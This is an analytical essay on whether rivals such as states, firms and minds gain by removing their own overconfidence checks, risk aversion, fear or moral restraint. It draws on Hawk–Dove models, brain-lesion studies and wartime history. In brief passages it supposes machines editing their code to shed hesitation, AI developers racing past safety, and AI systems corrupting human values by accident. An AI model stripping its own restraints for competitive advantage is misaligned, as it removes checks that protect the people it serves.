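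Even with good records, researchers can't tell whether a particular leader tends to overrate his chances, because he fights too few wars. If a leader always claimed a 70% chance of winning when the true chance was 50%, he would still win at least seven wars out of ten about 17% of the time, and few leaders fight that many. To find a general tendency, researchers have to pool the forecasts of many people, as Friedman did with his officials. Doing this for war would also require the forecasts of governments that considered attacking and decided against it.

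## Would a rival gain by removing its own hesitation?

Even perfect records of past leaders would only show how bold and cautious ones had fared. A rival deciding whether to make itself bolder needs to know whether it would do better than it does now. There is an argument that it has little choice:

1. When two rivals are otherwise equal, the one that hesitates less usually wins.
2. Rivals can remove their hesitation by training, drugs or surgery, by choosing bolder leaders or, if they are machines, by changing their code.
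3. Some rival will therefore remove its hesitation, and the others will have to follow or lose.

### Who makes the argument

Few writers make exactly this argument. More often, they argue more broadly that competition can eliminate anything that makes a rival less effective. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the study of Southern presidents, calls this value erosion. In *AI Governance* (2020), he starts from races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead, and argues that rivals under enough pressure will sacrifice any human value that reduces their performance. He suggests privacy and relative equality as current examples. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that groups can ignore a new technology until one of them gains an advantage from it. The rest must then adopt it or lose resources to that group.

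In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) answers the objection that life has improved through centuries of competition. He thinks this may have happened because industrial economies needed educated, free workers, and that the improvement could stop if machines replaced them. He expects overconfident leaders to make a race for advanced AI more dangerous than models of rational rivals predict, but he doesn't treat overconfidence as an advantage.

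Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a future in which people can copy their minds onto computers and edit them. Those who give up everything but work could outcompete those who keep love, humour and play. People who keep these traits might die out, or survive only by suppressing them. States that expected to fall behind might give up the traits before any rival had beaten them. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good reason to assume this won't happen, not that it will.

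In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, points out that machine-learning systems often fail in circumstances unlike those they learned from, and suspects that human values do too. Even well-meaning AI systems might therefore corrupt people's values by accident. This is a reason to be careful about altering oneself, but it doesn't show that competition rewards doing so.

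*Human Augmentation* (2021), a report by the British defence ministry and the German armed forces, suggests that national interest, more than ethics, might decide whether countries enhance their soldiers, because those that refuse could lose security and influence to those that go ahead. In 2017 Vladimir Putin warned a youth festival that scientists might one day create a soldier who could fight "without fear, compassion, regret or pain", and said the result might be worse than a nuclear bomb.

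Competition can also reward doubt. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that the Enlightenment's standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match European living standards. The commenter thinks societies can easily lose these standards without such pressure. If this is right, rivals have sometimes won by getting better at finding their own mistakes.

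### What each kind of hesitation does

Removing a rival's doubts would have a different effect from removing its risk aversion, fear or moral restraint. Suppose a state has disputes with three neighbours. Each prize is worth 100, each fight costs 30, and the state's chances of winning are 80%, 40% and 10%. At first it is so averse to risk that it fights only when it will probably win.

| | Fights it enters | Average gain |
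|---|---|---|
| Cautious state | The 80% one | 50 |
| Same state without its risk aversion | The 80% and 40% ones | 60 |
| Same state without its doubts | All three | 40 |

Without its risk aversion, the state also fights the second neighbour, which gains it 10 on average, and still leaves the third alone. But its chance of losing at least one fight rises from 20% to 68%, and if a defeat could destroy it, the extra 10 would not be worth that risk. Without its doubts, the state is sure of beating all three, so it fights them all. It then loses more on the third than it gains on the second, and ends up worse off than if it had stayed too cautious.

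Fear is a quicker reaction than either. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a woman, known as S.M., in whom a rare disease had destroyed the amygdala, a small structure that helps people react to threats, on both sides of the brain. She showed no fear when the researchers showed her snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and played her horror films. Criminals had held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and a violent partner had nearly killed her. The day after a man in a park put a knife to her throat, she went back to the same park. Living in a dangerous area explains part of this history, but the researchers thought she also failed to notice and avoid danger.

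In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a useful test for any change to human nature: if it would be an improvement, why hasn't evolution already made it? Sometimes there is a good answer. Circumstances may have changed, or what helped our ancestors have children may not be what we want now. Fear evolved to keep individuals alive, but a commander may want soldiers who care less about staying alive, so he could gain from a fearless army even though each soldier would be worse off.

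Armies have tried to reduce their soldiers' hesitation with drugs. German forces took methamphetamine in large quantities in 1940, and the British and Americans issued amphetamine. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen (2011) found that the Allies never had solid scientific grounds for using amphetamine against fatigue. They adopted it mostly because officers saw that it raised morale and made men more confident and aggressive. Because both sides used such drugs, we can learn little from the war's outcome about whether they helped.

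Dropping moral restraint gives a rival more methods to choose from, but opponents who learn of those methods may fight harder. In June 1941 Hitler ordered his army to shoot captured Soviet political officers. German commanders complained that this made the Red Army fight harder, because men who expected to be killed if captured had no reason to surrender, and Hitler suspended the order in May 1942. In 1945 many German soldiers fled west to surrender to the Americans and British, whom they expected to treat them better than the Soviets would. A reputation for restraint can therefore help win battles with less fighting. It helps less where the enemy can't learn of it or has nothing to gain by giving up.

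### Patients who felt less

The closest direct evidence comes from people whose brain injuries dulled their emotions. In one such study, *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), each participant started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, they could keep a dollar or invest it on a coin toss that returned $2.50 if they won and nothing if they lost. Each dollar invested therefore returned $1.25 on average. A player who always invested would end up with $25 on average and had only a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

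| | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 patients with damage to emotional areas | 84% | 85% | $25.70 |
| 19 healthy people | 58% | 41% | $22.80 |
| 7 patients with damage elsewhere | 61% | 37% | $20.07 |

Healthy people invested less after losing, although the coin had the same odds every time. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion invested just as readily as before. Given how often each group invested, the patients should have averaged about $24.20 and the healthy people about $22.90, a gap of $1.30. The actual gap was $2.90, so some of it was luck. The difference in behaviour is more convincing than the difference in earnings, although the groups were small and the patients' injuries varied.

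A later study supports the idea that emotion makes people shy of losses. Most people refuse an even chance of winning or losing similar sums. Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs (2010) offered such gambles to two women with amygdala damage, one of them S.M., and found that they minded losses far less than comparable people did. The two women still responded normally when the odds or the stakes changed. They seem to have lost their aversion to losses but kept the ability to weigh a gamble, and that kind of change is an advantage in the bargaining and investment examples.

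Eight years before the investment study, some of the same researchers had found that damage to brain areas involved in emotion hurt people's decisions. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Hanna Damasio and colleagues used a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. Players drew 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card and two paid $50, but some cards also carried penalties. Players weren't told that, for every ten cards, the $100 decks lost $250 overall and the $50 decks gained $250.

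Ten healthy people gradually moved to the $50 decks. They began to sweat slightly when about to choose a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. Six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes never developed this reaction and kept drawing from the bad decks. Three of the six eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose them.

Other researchers have questioned what this experiment shows. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so they may not have relied on an unconscious warning. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks paid well at first, because their heavy penalties came later. When they rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, patients with similar damage did as well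 as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original game because they couldn't give up a choice that had started well.

The two games reward opposite behaviour for two reasons. First, the risky choice is better on average in the investment game and worse in the card game. If winning a toss had paid only $1.50, people who invested 84% of the time would have ended up with about $15.80, and those who invested 58% of the time with about $17.10. Second, a lost toss gives no information about the next one, so the patients were right to ignore it, while a heavy penalty in the card game is a sign that the deck is bad.

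In real conflicts, as in the card game, people can learn from losses. A general can usually learn something about the enemy's strength from a lost battle, and one who felt nothing about the loss might be slower to change his plan. But neither game has an opponent, so neither can show what happens when both sides feel less.

### When both rivals can do it

The Hawk–Dove game gives the simplest answer. A rival that keeps its hesitation plays Dove, and one that removes it plays Hawk. Two Doves share the prize, and two equal Hawks each win half the time. The table shows one rival's average payoff in two conflicts.

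| | Rival keeps its hesitation | Rival sheds its hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prize 10, injury 4: keep | 5 | 0 |
| Prize 10, injury 4: shed | 10 | 3 |
| Prize 4, injury 10: keep | 2 | 0 |
| Prize 4, injury 10: shed | 4 | −3 |

When the prize is worth 10 and an injury costs 4, a rival does better by removing its hesitation, whatever the other does. If it alone kept hesitating, it would get nothing. Both therefore remove their hesitation, and each gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get if both hesitated.

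When the prize is worth 4 and an injured rival loses 10, a rival gains by removing its hesitation only if the other keeps its own. Against a rival that has already removed its hesitation, retreating loses nothing, while fighting loses 3 on average. The last step of the argument fails here because the best response to a reckless rival is to stay cautious.

This assumes that each rival cares about its own gains and not about its lead over the other. In the second conflict, a cautious rival gets 0 while its reckless opponent gets 4. If the cautious rival becomes reckless too, both lose 3 and stay even. A rival that cared only about keeping up would therefore remove its hesitation in both conflicts. Bostrom makes a related distinction between types that die out and types that survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth, though he thinks the survivors might eventually lose their property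 too. Losing 3 to stay even protects a rival poorly if a third rival stays out of the fight.

Both rivals in the first conflict would prefer to keep their hesitation, so they have a reason to agree to do so. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, separates races that leave everyone worse off, which the participants would all like to stop, from conflicts with rivals who want the destructive behaviour for its own sake. The usual remedy for a race is a credible agreement, but a rival who enjoys fighting has no reason to sign one. Agreements about hesitation would also be hard to check, because it is harder for an inspector to tell whether a government has stopped listening to its doubters than to count its missiles.

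Bostrom thinks that only a single authority without outside competitors could reliably protect traits that competition punishes, but he describes how they might also survive a war in which agents can form lasting alliances. Because each side needs their support, some of the less efficient agents may strike a good bargain with the side that wins. Plants and animals competing for the same ground can't make such bargains, so comparisons with natural selection may exaggerate the danger to cautious rivals.

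### A change that cannot be undone

Rivals can also face one of these conflicts and then the other. Suppose two rivals will have ten disputes over a prize of 10 with an injury cost of 4, and then ten over a prize of 4 with an injury cost of 10. Each can either remove its hesitation permanently or stay flexible, fighting in the first ten disputes and hesitating in the last ten. The table shows one rival's total payoff.

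| | Other is flexible | Other has changed permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 50 | 30 |
| Changed permanently | 70 | 0 |

A rival that permanently removes its hesitation gains 20 if the other stays flexible, because the flexible rival gives way in each of the last ten disputes. If the other has also changed permanently, the first does 30 worse than if it had stayed flexible, because it can't stop fighting when fighting is no longer worthwhile. So the decision to change permanently is itself a Hawk–Dove game. A rival gains on average from the change only if the chance that the other will do the same is below 40%. The gain comes entirely from the other's retreat, so the other must be able to see that the change is permanent.

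A permanent change in beliefs has another drawback. A rival that has removed its risk aversion but still judges the odds correctly will notice when they get worse. One that has removed its doubts may not, and would then see no reason to reverse the change even if it could. Dai's concern about values in unfamiliar circumstances also applies here, because nobody can test how an altered mind will behave in conditions that haven't arisen yet. For example, a person whose reasoning leads him to a massacre may stop because it feels wrong, but if he has removed that feeling, it can no longer stop him when his reasoning is mistaken.

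Johnson and Fowler suggest that people inherited too much confidence for modern wars. That would be the same trap, since people can't simply switch that confidence off.

A rival that can still remove its hesitation later loses little by waiting. In the first conflict, a rival that delays by one dispute loses at most 5 (if the other still hesitates) or 3 (if it doesn't). A rival that makes the change permanently and too early can lose 3 in every later dispute. This favours waiting unless a single early dispute could decide everything, or whoever changes first can force the other to retreat for good.

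### Acting boldly without changing

A rival may not need to remove its own hesitation. Under Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, agents with good values can copy any strategy their competitors use while keeping their own goals. A cautious government could work out where a reckless one would attack, and attack there itself only when it expected to gain. In the example of the three neighbours, it would do better than the state without doubts by fighting the first two and leaving the third alone.

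Carlsmith lists several ways in which the assumption could fail. Some rivals may be willing to lie or steal when others aren't. The winning strategy may itself cause the suffering that a good agent wants to prevent. And less reflective or less cautious rivals may have an advantage, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards. He gives no evidence that any of these possibilities decides real conflicts. The last matters most here, and one clear case of it appears in the models, where an opponent gives way only because it believes its rival can't hold back.

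A rival can sometimes get even this advantage by appointing someone bolder. In the earlier example of two firms, one gained by hiring an overconfident manager. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) that an owner can do the same with a manager who understands the market, by rewarding him for sales. Suppose each unit now costs 30 to make and sells for 30 more than before. If one owner pays his manager for sales alone, that owner again earns 1,800 and the other earns 900.

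The owner can also choose how aggressive to make his manager. In Fershtman and Judd's model, when each owner does this to maximize his own profit, both pay their managers as if a unit cost only 6. Each firm then produces 48 units and earns 1,152, which is less than it would earn if neither owner could offer such contracts.

A less aggressive agent is sometimes better. Fershtman and Judd also considered firms that sell slightly different products and compete on price. In this market, each owner wants a manager who cares less about sales than about profit, because such a manager keeps his price high and the rival responds by raising its own. An owner who had permanently made himself more aggressive would be at a disadvantage there, but one who had hired an aggressive manager could write a new contract.

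In a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann (2004), participants acting as owners used this method less than the theory predicts. They could pay managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, and they rarely chose the bonus. They were right not to, because rival managers facing a manager with a bonus cut their output less than the theory predicts.

Delegation also has a weakness that a permanent change avoids. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing his efforts to limit the Korean War. Truman's power to dismiss him protected the United States from a commander who wanted a wider war. But an enemy who knows that a government can dismiss a bold general has less reason to fear him, and may wait for the dismissal.
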